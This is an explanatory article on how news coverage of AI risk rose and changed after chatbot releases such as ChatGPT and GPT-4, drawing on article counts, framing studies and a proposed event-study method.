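# AI Risk in the News: Chatbot Releases, Journalists' Incentives and Public Perception

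## How news attention works and what could link it to chatbot releases

In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, which is a program that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. News coverage of both artificial intelligence (AI) and its dangers multiplied afterwards. Attention has risen and fallen several times since, often close to the release of a new model but sometimes when no release was near.

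Researchers who study the news use "AI risk" to cover many harms, including fraud with cloned voices, biased decisions about loans or job applicants, false information, cyberattacks and job losses. The most extreme is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Many sources call this existential risk, a term that can also cover a permanent collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. A rise in risk coverage may therefore consist mostly of stories about phone scams and school essays that barely mention extinction.

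### Terms and measures

News attention is how much coverage a subject gets in a period. Researchers usually measure it by counting articles or calculating the subject's share of all articles, and the choice of measure can affect whether a subject counts as hyped. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Disappointment or hype?* that some scholars look only for a relative increase, so a technology with 50 articles a year can count as hyped if it had far fewer before. Others look at absolute volume, because heavy coverage can influence public opinion and policy in a way that 50 articles cannot.

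The number of articles about AI's dangers also depends on how many articles cover AI and what share of those cover its dangers, and the two can change separately. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI in a month, 20 of them about dangers, and a launch then raises the monthly total to 300. If the share stays at one fifth, the paper now runs 60 articles about dangers, three times as many, even though it describes AI as no more dangerous than before. If the share also doubles, the paper runs 120. Much of the argument about releases is over whether the share rose or only the total did.

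A news peg is an event that gives a newsroom a reason to run a story today, such as a product launch, report, court ruling or resignation. Reporters often have material on a long-running problem for months before a peg appears.

Framing is the choice of what to stress in a story, which suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. When a company releases a chatbot that can write working software, one reporter might describe a small firm that built its own booking system in an afternoon, interview the company's head of product and explain what a subscription costs. Another might describe a graduate who cannot find a first job as a programmer, interview a labour economist and ask whether the government should pay for retraining. Both stories may be accurate, but readers come away with different ideas of what happened.

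To compare frames across hundreds of stories, researchers use content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by people or software. Vicsek and her co-authors studied 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, such as whether it mentioned benefits or costs and whom it cited. The researchers checked the coders' agreement on a subset using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their scores generally exceeded 0.80. For larger collections, researchers use software. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every sentence about ChatGPT in 2,056 Dutch articles as negative, neutral or positive, and compared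 100 of its labels with a human coder's. Alpha was 0.78, which is respectable, but the software could still misread irony or a quoted opinion.

### Why coverage comes in spikes

The oldest of the theories comes from *Up and Down with Ecology*, an article on pollution by the American economist Anthony Downs (1972). He argued that a domestic problem "suddenly leaps into prominence, remains there for a short time" and then fades, still largely unsolved. He divided this issue-attention cycle into five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, the problem exists but alarms only experts and interest groups. The second stage is alarmed discovery, along with enthusiasm for solving the problem. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, interest declines. The fifth is a long post-problem stage with "spasmodic recurrences of interest" (Downs, quoted in Cahn), when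 attention is lower than at the peak but higher than before the discovery. On a graph, attention would rise steeply, level off briefly, and then fall gradually to a level above where it started.

Guy Peters and Hogwood (1985) noted that Downs based his account on a perception of how attention moves, with no data on attention itself. His theory is also mainly about the public, and editors have their own reasons for dropping a story. In The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), the political scientist Danny Hayes writes that a dramatic event brings heavy coverage, but journalists move on to fresher stories unless new events give them more to report. He adds that consensus makes a poor narrative. If he is right, a danger that experts dispute in public should stay in the news longer than one they agree on.

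Other scholars attribute the spike to journalism itself. The Dutch media researcher Peter Vasterman (1995) warned that a jump in news about a problem need not mean the problem is getting worse, with examples including sexual abuse, corruption and flesh-eating viruses. Vasterman later defined a media hype as a news wave that is triggered by one event and then enlarged by the routines of news production. In *News waves in a changing media landscape 1950-2014*, van Atteveldt, Ruigrok and colleagues (2018) describe three feedback loops that could enlarge a wave. Within a newsroom, covering a theme makes further items on it seem newsworthy. Between newsrooms, reporters follow rivals because missing the big story hurts them more than an exclusive would help them. Outside the newsroom, coverage makes the public curious and prompts politicians to comment, and their interest then justifies more coverage.

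Van Atteveldt and co-authors also measured the shape of news waves in about four million articles from one Dutch newspaper, *De Telegraaf*. Their software grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and it flagged a possible wave when attention to a topic stood more than three standard deviations above its average for the year. The typical wave had a small lead-up, a sharp and narrow peak and a slow decline. The 1950s had more waves than the 1970s, and the count rose again only later, although the researchers had expected fiercer competition to produce ever more waves. This pattern is hard to explain by modern commercial pressure alone, but data from a single newspaper cannot show how outlets affect one another.

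The word "hype" implies that journalists overdid it. No one has an objective standard for how much coverage an event deserves, so Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave proposed the more neutral term "media storm". Hardy's 2016 doctoral thesis defines a storm as coverage that rises explosively, takes up a large share of the news, lasts for some time and appears in several outlets. This implies a broader peak than Vasterman's wave, as attention jumps, stays high for a week or more and dies down gradually. Real storms vary, and *From Showers to Hurricanes* sorts two decades of American ones into types by the course their coverage took.

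To study media storms, Hardy interviewed sixteen Belgian editors and news managers, seven of them just after the Brussels bombings of March 2016. Hardy found that a storm starts when editors lower their threshold and run a minor related item they would normally drop, and continues because they imitate other outlets more than usual. They imitated less when the event was plainly enormous, as the bombings were. Editors copy most when they cannot tell how big a story is, as with a new chatbot of unknown importance.

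*Catching Fire in the News*, a 2026 book by Boydstun, Jill Laufer, Dallas Card and Noah Smith, examines why some striking events get heavy coverage while near-identical ones get little. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, the book traces media storms to three ingredients: a newsworthy event, a connection to something people already care about, and free space in the news together with prominent people who pass the story on. On this account, the same launch could set off a storm in a quiet month and get little coverage during an election.

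Theories of moral panic predict the tone of coverage as well as its volume. Sociologists coined the term for periods of intense, hostile public debate about a group or a practice. Dubèl and co-authors list five features from this literature: growing concern, hostility towards the supposed cause, some consensus about the threat, exaggeration of the threat, and a sudden eruption. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) applies the idea to novels, radio and smartphones. It describes a repeating cycle in which public worry about a new technology builds and politicians respond by funding research. Researchers start from scratch instead of building on work about the previous technology, and the next technology arrives before they have useful answers.

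For ChatGPT, this would mean that coverage increased and became more negative over the first months. Dubèl and co-authors tested that in the Netherlands and found no clear sign of a panic. The theory also has a weakness, because one of its five features is disproportion, which nobody can establish without knowing how large the threat is. When a technology's worst effects lie in the future, people dispute the size of the threat. Not every contested technology starts the cycle, either. Nisbet (2006) used 25 years of coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* to explain why genetically modified crops caused so little controversy in the United States compared with the rest of the world. Part of the explanation was which kind of journalist covered the crops and how much attention the opinion pages gave them.

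Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises about the future give technological ventures their momentum, especially before a product has proved useful, when investors must keep paying. Warnings can accompany these promises. Selin (2006) describes nanotechnology as "saturated in futuristic promises and threats" from the start, including the threat of swarms of self-copying machines. Critics of AI companies make a related argument that some criticism, which they call criti-hype, accepts a company's claims about its product's power and so helps to advertise the product. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, observe that reporters have to engage with hype, whether or not they believe it, because their job is to chronicle what is new.

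The consultancy Gartner's popular "hype cycle" shows expectations for a technology rising to one peak, falling into one trough and then levelling off. Vicsek and her co-authors report the criticism that this is a folk theory. Studies of actual technologies have found several peaks, competing stories at the same time, and excited language that does not rise and fall with the volume of coverage. AI fits these findings better than it fits the hype cycle. In the three American newspapers that Vicsek's team examined, coverage rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and fell again, all before ChatGPT existed, so attention to AI could rise and fall without a popular chatbot.

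### Five explanations of a rise after a release

These theories describe how spikes in news coverage grow and fade, but they don't explain why more coverage of danger should follow a chatbot release in particular. There are at least five possible reasons.

The simplest explanation is that a launch gives editors a news peg, a timely reason to run a piece they already had in mind about voice fraud or job losses. If this is the only link, articles about danger should increase roughly in proportion to all articles about AI, then decline within weeks as the launch stops being news. An equally prominent lawsuit or resignation should have the same effect.

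Another possible cause is that people can try the product. Anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT, and a reporter or a teacher could find its faults in ten minutes. If so, a public release should raise coverage far more than the announcement of an equally capable model that only selected companies may use. The volume of news should follow the number of users more closely than the launch date. The stories should focus on dangers that users run into, such as invented facts and cheating at school, and coverage of extinction risk should rise least because users can't observe that risk by trying the product.

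A release may also be real evidence about what AI can do and what harm it could cause, in which case journalists are reporting a change in the world. The rise in coverage should then depend on how large an advance the model is, regardless of the marketing budget. A minor upgrade should get little coverage, and a worrying test result or an accident should make news even in a month without a launch. Stories should name the specific ability that caused the worry, and coverage should settle at a higher level afterwards, because evidence stays relevant longer than a news peg. This explanation is the hardest of the five to check, because there is no register of AI dangers to compare with the number of stories, as there is for earthquakes or traffic accidents. Researchers have only partial substitutes, such as test scores and lists of incidents.

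Companies and campaigners also choose when to speak. A company may give interviews about the power and risks of its technology in launch week, and a campaign group may hold back an open letter until reporters are paying attention. If so, statements and reports would cluster around release dates, and stories about AI's dangers would rely on them for quotations. Coverage might even rise before the launch, as executives brief reporters in advance. If similar letters get just as much coverage in quiet weeks, their coverage doesn't depend on being timed to a release.

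The remaining possibility is that newsrooms copy one another. If they do, coverage should spread over days from a few leading outlets to the rest, with the same angle and the same experts, and late stories should add no new facts. When dozens of outlets publish within an hour of a press conference, they are responding to the press conference. Copying should also lead editors to cover small incidents they would have ignored a month earlier, so that the number of stories grows faster than the number of events.

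All five causes can operate at once, and a big launch tends to trigger them all in the same week, so a peak in coverage just after a release is weak evidence for any one of them. The causes are easier to separate when only some are present, as with a powerful model that the public cannot use, an accident when there is no product to sell, a campaign in August when news is slow, or a major launch on the day of a national election.

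Frequent releases also make timing alone weak evidence of a link. If developers between them release a notable model every fourteen days, every day falls within a week of a release, and so does every spike in coverage, whatever caused it. To show that releases drive the spikes, researchers have to show that the two coincide more often than they would by chance, or that bigger releases bring bigger rises in coverage.

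## Article counts before and after releases

The most detailed before-and-after count covers the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared AI news from the six months before the launch with that from the six months after. To capture the coverage most people see, they took a ranking of the 25 most visited news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Eighteen English-language sites remained, eight of them American, five British and five Indian.

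For each site, the researchers searched Google for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning" and retrieved 15,539 articles. Nearly a third were duplicates or near-duplicates, and another 4,525 did not mention AI in the body text. Removing both groups left 5,846 articles.

The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The paper's abstract describes this as a tenfold rise, while its main text gives "more than 6 times". The averages support the lower figure, since 842 divided by 132 is about 6.4.

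Growth varied widely between sites. Forbes already ran more AI stories than any other site in the sample, and its count still grew more than sixfold. BuzzFeed's grew about threefold and the Indian sites' roughly tenfold. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months.

Part of the rise could come from the search engine. Ryazanov and his co-authors mention signs that Google favours recent pages, but they could not tell whether this affected their sample. If it did, the true rise was smaller than 6.4-fold. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) describes a more obvious form of the same problem in Google News, which listed at most twenty articles a day for dates more than two months old but about 150 a day for recent dates. Counts from those lists would have shown a sevenfold rise even if newsrooms had published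 the same amount throughout, so Karanouh used a commercial news database instead.

### More articles or more emphasis on danger

To measure the emphasis on danger, Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI with the kinds of situation its words describe, such as a warning. They counted the kinds that involve risk, warning, harm, crime or weapons as danger frames. The share of articles containing at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% afterwards.

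Multiplying each share by the monthly number of articles gives the number of articles with a danger frame:

| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 |
| Share with a danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.19 |
| Articles per month with a danger frame | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6 |

Most of the extra danger coverage came from an increase in AI coverage of every kind. The number of danger articles rose 7.6-fold, which is the product of a 6.4-fold rise in the volume of AI coverage and a 1.19-fold rise in the share about danger. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the sites would still have run about 317 danger articles a month, so volume alone accounts for 267 of the 327 extra articles. If only the share had risen, the monthly number would have gone from 50 to 59.

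The split is approximate because a single sentence can put an article in the danger column. Articles after the launch mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average against 8.8, which gave each of them more chances to qualify. This doesn't fully explain the increase, because danger frames also grew as a share of all the frames the software found, from 1.76% to 2.19%. Some danger frames come from sentences where AI isn't the source of the danger, such as one about AI catching fraudsters. When the researchers read a sample of sentences with danger frames, AI was the source more often after the launch than before, so the 1.19-fold figure may understate how far the emphasis changed.

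Figures for a single newspaper over ten years show a much larger rise but don't allow the same split. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. Both percentages are of everything the newspaper published, so the share would also have risen if the newspaper had written far more about AI in the same tone.

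### The two-month delay

ChatGPT got some attention at its launch, but most of the coverage came later. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, tracked online stories with Media Cloud, a news database, and television stories with data from the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide. According to CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, online coverage took off in January and February 2023, about two months after the launch, whereas an ordinary news event produces a burst of stories within days. Television channels began to run nearly daily stories at about the same time, led by the business channel CNBC. In those weeks BuzzFeed announced it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft put a ChatGPT-powered chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard.

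Karanouh's monthly counts follow the same pattern. For December 2022, the database returned 748 headlines about AI or ChatGPT from 100 popular outlets, mostly American and European. The number then roughly doubled each month, reaching 2,716 in February 2023.

This delay fits poorly with the idea that the launch served mainly as a news peg. It fits better with the idea that coverage grew as people tried ChatGPT, which passed a million users within days and kept growing. It also fits the idea that editors decided chatbots mattered once two of the world's largest companies were competing over them. Bing's chatbot and Bard were also releases, so the delay isn't evidence against the effect of releases in general, but it does mean that the launch of 30 November can't account for all of the 842 articles a month. In most of the outlets that Ryazanov's team studied, between a quarter and a half of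 the later articles did not mention ChatGPT.

Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, sorted 24,827 English-language articles by topic and plotted them by week. Articles about companies' technology peaked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, just after Google announced Bard on 6 February and Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February. But about one in eight items in the collection came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mostly distribute press releases. Companies issue press releases when they have something to sell, so a peak in this collection may partly reflect more publicity from companies.

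The release of the new Bing also let reporters produce their own stories about AI danger by testing the chatbot. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* published a long, unsettling conversation with it, and Microsoft's chief technology officer later called the article one of the most-read in the paper's history. Other newsrooms chased the story, in what Techdirt's *2023* calls a "headline competition". *2023* is a hostile review of that year's coverage by a critic of AI panic, and it gives no article counts.

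### Coverage before ChatGPT

A twelve-month window is too short to show whether AI news had surged before. Vicsek and colleagues looked at three American dailies over a longer period, from 2010 to 2024, and counted the articles for which the ProQuest database lists AI as a main subject. The number peaked in 2019, dipped, and then surged in 2023.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, put the earlier peak in 2018. They counted articles in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* that mentioned AI at least twice in the text or once in the title or summary. The exact peak year evidently depends on the outlets and the search rule, but both counts show a decline before ChatGPT.

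In Nguyen and Hekman's sample, the number of articles and their focus also changed separately. Articles mainly about government and regulation rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, a year after total coverage peaked.

Ryazanov's "before" period, June to November 2022, fell during the dip, when the three American dailies were running fewer AI stories than in 2019, although many more than in the early 2010s. For those papers, the ChatGPT surge would look smaller compared with 2019 than with 2022.

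The press has covered extinction risk from AI for longer than it has covered chatbots. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned more than 2,000 English-language news articles since 2005, with a clear upturn from about 2017. British newspapers published about 200 of them, the first in 2007, which averages about a dozen a year.

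The British articles had pegs, but hardly any were product launches:

- In 2012 the University of Cambridge set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies.
- In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote an article for *The Independent* inspired by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*.
- In 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against autonomous weapons, and Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat.
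- In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival.

Nerlich thinks advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern probably helped cause the upturn of 2017. That October the London company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, and the *Financial Times* referred to Musk's warning about "summoning the demon" in its report. The public couldn't use AlphaGo Zero, so this is a small example of news of a technical advance prompting talk of danger without a product launch.

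The search misses articles that use "human extinction" or "the end of humanity" instead of "existential risk", and it includes articles that use "existential risk" for something smaller, such as the collapse of an industry. It still shows that journalists were covering the subject, and several of its best-known spokesmen, years before OpenAI released a chatbot.

### The spring of 2023

Warnings about extinction reached a much larger audience in 2023, in a few months crowded with releases, letters and political meetings.

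| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 and 7 February | Google announces Bard; Microsoft launches the new Bing |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to a limited number of users |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and warns about the dangers of AI |
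| 4 May | The White House meets the heads of large technology companies |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, publishes a statement on extinction |

The March article count combines coverage of GPT-4's release with coverage of the pause letter, which came out eight days later, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The two events weren't independent, either, because the release gave campaigners an occasion for the letter, which asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

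May is a better test, because the main warnings came seven to eleven weeks after GPT-4. Xian and colleagues found a surge in articles on regulation and security in the week of 7 May, and they suggest that the White House meeting may have caused it. Hinton's departure, which British papers were reporting by 2 May, is an equally plausible cause. The researchers matched peaks to events by date, and their data don't favour either explanation. Still, news about products peaked after product launches, while news about regulation peaked after the meeting and the resignation. The two topics should have peaked together if releases drove all the coverage.

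The one-sentence statement of 30 May began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Nerlich writes that AI as an existential risk had become a major talking point by then. Her timeline has no weekly figures, so it can't show how much of the increase followed GPT-4, the letter, Hinton or the statement.

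All of these events except the February announcements also fall in the last three months of Ryazanov's "after" period, which ended one day after the extinction statement. The average of 842 articles a month covers a period that included two months of modest coverage, a contest between Microsoft and Google, a new model, a petition, a famous resignation and a warning signed by the companies' chiefs. Ryazanov and his co-authors say they do not establish a causal link between the release and the changes they found.

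In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were actually about AI. Three readers classified a piece as short-term if its central argument concerned a concrete, present danger, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, and as long-term if it concerned hypothetical or existential dangers. Thirty-one pieces were short-term, 11 were long-term and 32 did not argue about risk.

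Article counts rose sharply from January 2023, with the largest rise in short-term pieces and a more modest one in long-term pieces. This is the pattern to expect if people were reacting to a product they could try. However, the sample is tiny, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, so one contributor's habits could change the result.

### Releases since 2023

*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) gives daily article counts, which are more informative than monthly ones. The outlets it covers published an average of 14.7 articles about AI a day, and only four days were statistical outliers. The largest was 13 July 2023, when Google launched Bard in Brazil. Two more, 27 and 28 February 2024, followed new rules from Brazil's electoral court on the use of AI in campaigns. On the fourth, 22 February 2024, the chipmaker Nvidia gained 277 billion dollars in market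 value.

One of the four outlier days coincided with a chatbot release, the launch of Google's Bard. Google replaced Bard with a new chatbot, Gemini, in February 2024 without producing an outlier day. The Bard launch explains only part of the peak that day. Of the 53 articles published, 19 were about Bard. The other 34 were more than twice a normal day's total, so something else was also making news.

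The daily article counts of the ten most active Brazilian outlets rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.73. Newsrooms could produce this pattern by reacting to the same events or by copying one another, and correlations are not enough to distinguish the two.

Coverage does not necessarily keep rising as companies release new models. Dutch newspapers ran fewer articles about ChatGPT as 2023 went on, and the wave of coverage of extinction risk in September 2026 followed a resignation.

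Counts of articles by release date are scarce for 2025 and 2026, and the idea that releases drive coverage is largely untested on models from those years. For *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, the media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 outlets. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of the coverage, the Chinese rival DeepSeek in 19% and Google's Gemini in 11%. DeepSeek's share suggests that a newcomer can attract a lot of attention. But these yearly totals would be the same whether the articles appeared in one week or over twelve months. The preprint *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, including trends in their volume. Researchers could compare daily counts from a collection of that size with release dates.

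GDELT is free and covers much of the world, but its raw totals need heavy cleaning. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used 40 search terms to collect 921,057 links to AI articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only sites on a curated list of news outlets, to exclude aggregators and distributors of press releases, which left 178,172 links. Missing pages and paywalls reduced the usable articles to 31,252. A launch that prompts many press releases and reposts would therefore sharply raise the raw count even if reporters had written very little.

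### How an event study would separate the causes

Researchers who measure a release's effect by comparing article counts before and after it attribute the whole difference to the release. Suppose a newspaper runs one AI article on the first day of a period, two on the second, and so on up to 120 on the last, and a company releases a chatbot on day 61. The average is 30.5 articles a day before the release and 90.5 from that day on. The average nearly tripled, but the release had no effect, because the daily number grew by one a day both before and after it.

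An interrupted time series deals with this problem by estimating the existing trend first. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) uses the method on the wording of headlines, and it would work equally well on the number of articles. In its simplest form the model is

articles on a given day = a + b × T + c × D + d × P + random variation.

T is the number of days since the start of the data. D is 0 before the launch and 1 from the launch onwards. P is 0 before the launch and the number of days since the launch after that. The estimate of b gives the rate of growth before the launch, c gives the jump at the launch, and d gives any change in the rate of growth afterwards. For the invented newspaper, b would be 1 and both c and d would be 0.

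With only one launch, c also includes the effect of anything else that happened that day. An event study reduces this problem by repeating the comparison over many launches. For each launch, researchers use the trend and ordinary patterns, such as quiet weekends, to predict how many articles would have appeared without it. They subtract this prediction from the actual number and average the differences across launches. An election or accident that falls near one launch will be far from the others, so its influence on the average shrinks as the number of launches grows.

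Financial economists already study AI releases in this way, though they measure share prices or bond yields. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists the dates of 29 releases of leading models from five companies and 36 releases from other providers, with windows of two to six trading days. A media researcher could count articles around the same dates. If releases drive coverage, article counts should rise more after the 29 leading-model releases than after the other 36. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) first removes the movements in bond yields that economic surprises, market volatility and the general mood of the news would predict. A newspaper study could similarly allow for wars, elections and other stories that compete for space.

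A short window keeps out other events but can miss coverage that builds slowly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about chatbots, sets each company's window to the shortest gap between two of its releases, which limits the overlap between one launch and the next. Rival companies' launches can still fall inside the window. A window of less than eight days would keep the pause letter out of the estimate for GPT-4, but it would miss most of the coverage that followed ChatGPT, which built up over two months. An event study with a window that short might therefore show little effect from ChatGPT's release.

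Because releases are now so frequent, researchers also need to check whether a rise in coverage around them could be a coincidence. They can pick the same number of dates at random, calculate the average rise around those dates, and repeat this a thousand times. If the average rise around the real release dates is larger than the rise for nearly all the random sets, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Researchers should run the analysis twice, once on the number of AI articles and once on the share that mention danger. If only the number rises, releases bring more news about AI but don't make it more alarming.

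The model would need to include the dates of letters, resignations, hearings and accidents to estimate the effect of each separately. This works when the events are at least a few days apart. Bard and the new Bing came one day apart, so the only way to separate their effects is to read the articles and record which product each one is about, as in the Brazilian study.

Even a good event study can't show whether a release led to later events that also drew coverage. Suppose it found a small rise in articles after GPT-4 and a much larger one after the pause letter. Someone who thinks releases drive coverage could reply that there would have been no such letter without GPT-4. A sceptic could answer that the campaigners had been worried for years and would have found another occasion. To resolve this, we would need to know when the campaigners began drafting the letter and why they published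 it when they did.

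## Which dangers the coverage describes, and in what tone

Researchers have three main ways to find out which dangers the coverage describes and whether it presents AI as their cause or their remedy, which article counts can't show. These methods can produce different results for the same article.

### Sentiment, danger frames and risk categories

Suppose a newspaper runs a story headlined "Bank's new AI catches phone scammers", and near the end a union official warns that the AI will eliminate jobs.

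Sentiment analysis sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral. Someone who coded only the headline would call this one positive. Simple software that adds up scores for individual words might call it negative because of the word "scammers". Language models can take more account of context. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) gave two such models whole articles and asked whether each story represented AI positively, negatively or neutrally.

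Ryazanov and colleagues took the danger frames they counted from FrameNet, a database that links words to types of situation and to the roles people and things play in them. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" triggers the Warning frame, with the artists as the speaker. Either the scammers or the union official would be enough to make the bank story count as a danger story, even though the AI in it is used lawfully.

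Risk categories record which harm an article attributes to AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect of AI in each article and assign each summary to a category. For the bank story, the model should list the job losses as a societal risk and leave out the scams, because AI prevented them.

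The same story can therefore count as good news, a story about danger and a story about jobs. None of the three measures can show whether the union official is right.

### AI as the source of danger

Ryazanov and colleagues drew 200 sentences with a danger frame from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 200 from the six months after, to find out how often AI was the source of the danger. Two coders marked each sentence as negative if AI was the source, positive if AI worked against the danger, and neutral if there was no clear risk or if benefits balanced it. One coder found AI to be the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Chance could produce a difference of about nine percentage points in samples of this size, far less than either coder found.

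These percentages apply only to sentences that contain a danger frame, and such frames were about 2% of all the frames the software found. On a rough calculation from the first coder's figures, frames presenting AI as a source of danger more than doubled, from about 0.6% of all frames (35% of 1.76%) to about 1.4% (64% of 2.19%). These shares are low partly because the software found eight or nine frames in an average sentence, and most described something as ordinary as a person making a statement.

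Fraud and abuse account for much of the growth. Deepfakes (faked images, sound or video of real people) made news in both periods, but programs that write text led to new stories about cheating in exams and more convincing fraudulent emails. Some articles also reported that conversations with chatbots had harmed people's mental health.

The other large increase was in unspecified threats, as when a speaker refers to "the dangers of AI" and a reader can't tell whether that means phone scams or extinction. Such threats rose from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. These increases made up about half of the first coder's total rise and two fifths of the second's.

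Warnings tripled as a share of all frames. The frame for a risky situation, where the sentence names something dangerous but need not say who is in danger, grew by 87%. The frame for being at risk, where the sentence names whoever is in danger, grew by only 39%. The frame for predicaments, which the word "problem" usually triggers, fell by 39%, and the researchers could not explain why.

Ryazanov and colleagues describe the later coverage as much more alarmist. "Alarmist" implies that the alarm was excessive, but a count of frames can't show that. The months after the launch included the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. A reporter who accurately wrote that Hinton had warned about AI added as much to the count as one who exaggerated. The threefold rise could mean that more people were giving warnings, that journalists had become keener to quote them,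 or both.

### Where extinction ranks

The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues directly estimates how much coverage concerns extinction. It covers English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o found at least one negative effect of AI in 16,312 articles. The table shows the share of those articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article can count in several rows.

| Risk | Share of articles reporting harm | Typical subjects |
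|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, financial instability, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, loss of creativity, mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, sexual images, help with making weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | The end of humanity, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy, water, mining |

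Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, appearing in about one in fourteen of the 16,312 articles. That figure overstates the share about extinction, because the category includes a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. The 16,312 articles were 38% of the 42,853 that the researchers had downloaded, and existential risk appeared in just under 3% of that larger set.

In a test on 1,060 summaries that people had already coded, GPT-4o put 155 into a plainly wrong risk category. The researchers reported only the six of their twelve categories that the model detected well enough, so existential risk could rank lower on the full list. Paywalls and missing pages kept them from downloading about three quarters of the articles they had selected, which leaves subscription newspapers under-represented.

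The order of the top two categories was the same in every region. Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and the least in Africa. It also appeared more often in outlets on the political right (9.1%) than in those on the left (6.8%). Environmental risk appeared more often on the left (2.4% of articles) than on the right (0.7%). Outlets at both ends of the political spectrum reported nearly every kind of risk more often than those rated least biased.

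A single category of harm can cover very different complaints. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues sorted harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. Right-wing American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

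The emphasis also differed by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles mentioning deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

The six-country study does not give a separate figure for extinction. It counts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. The category also includes software that works badly, so the share about extinction is much lower than 20.0%. Articles in this category were mostly about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards in left-leaning outlets, and about dangerous abilities and catastrophe in right-leaning ones.

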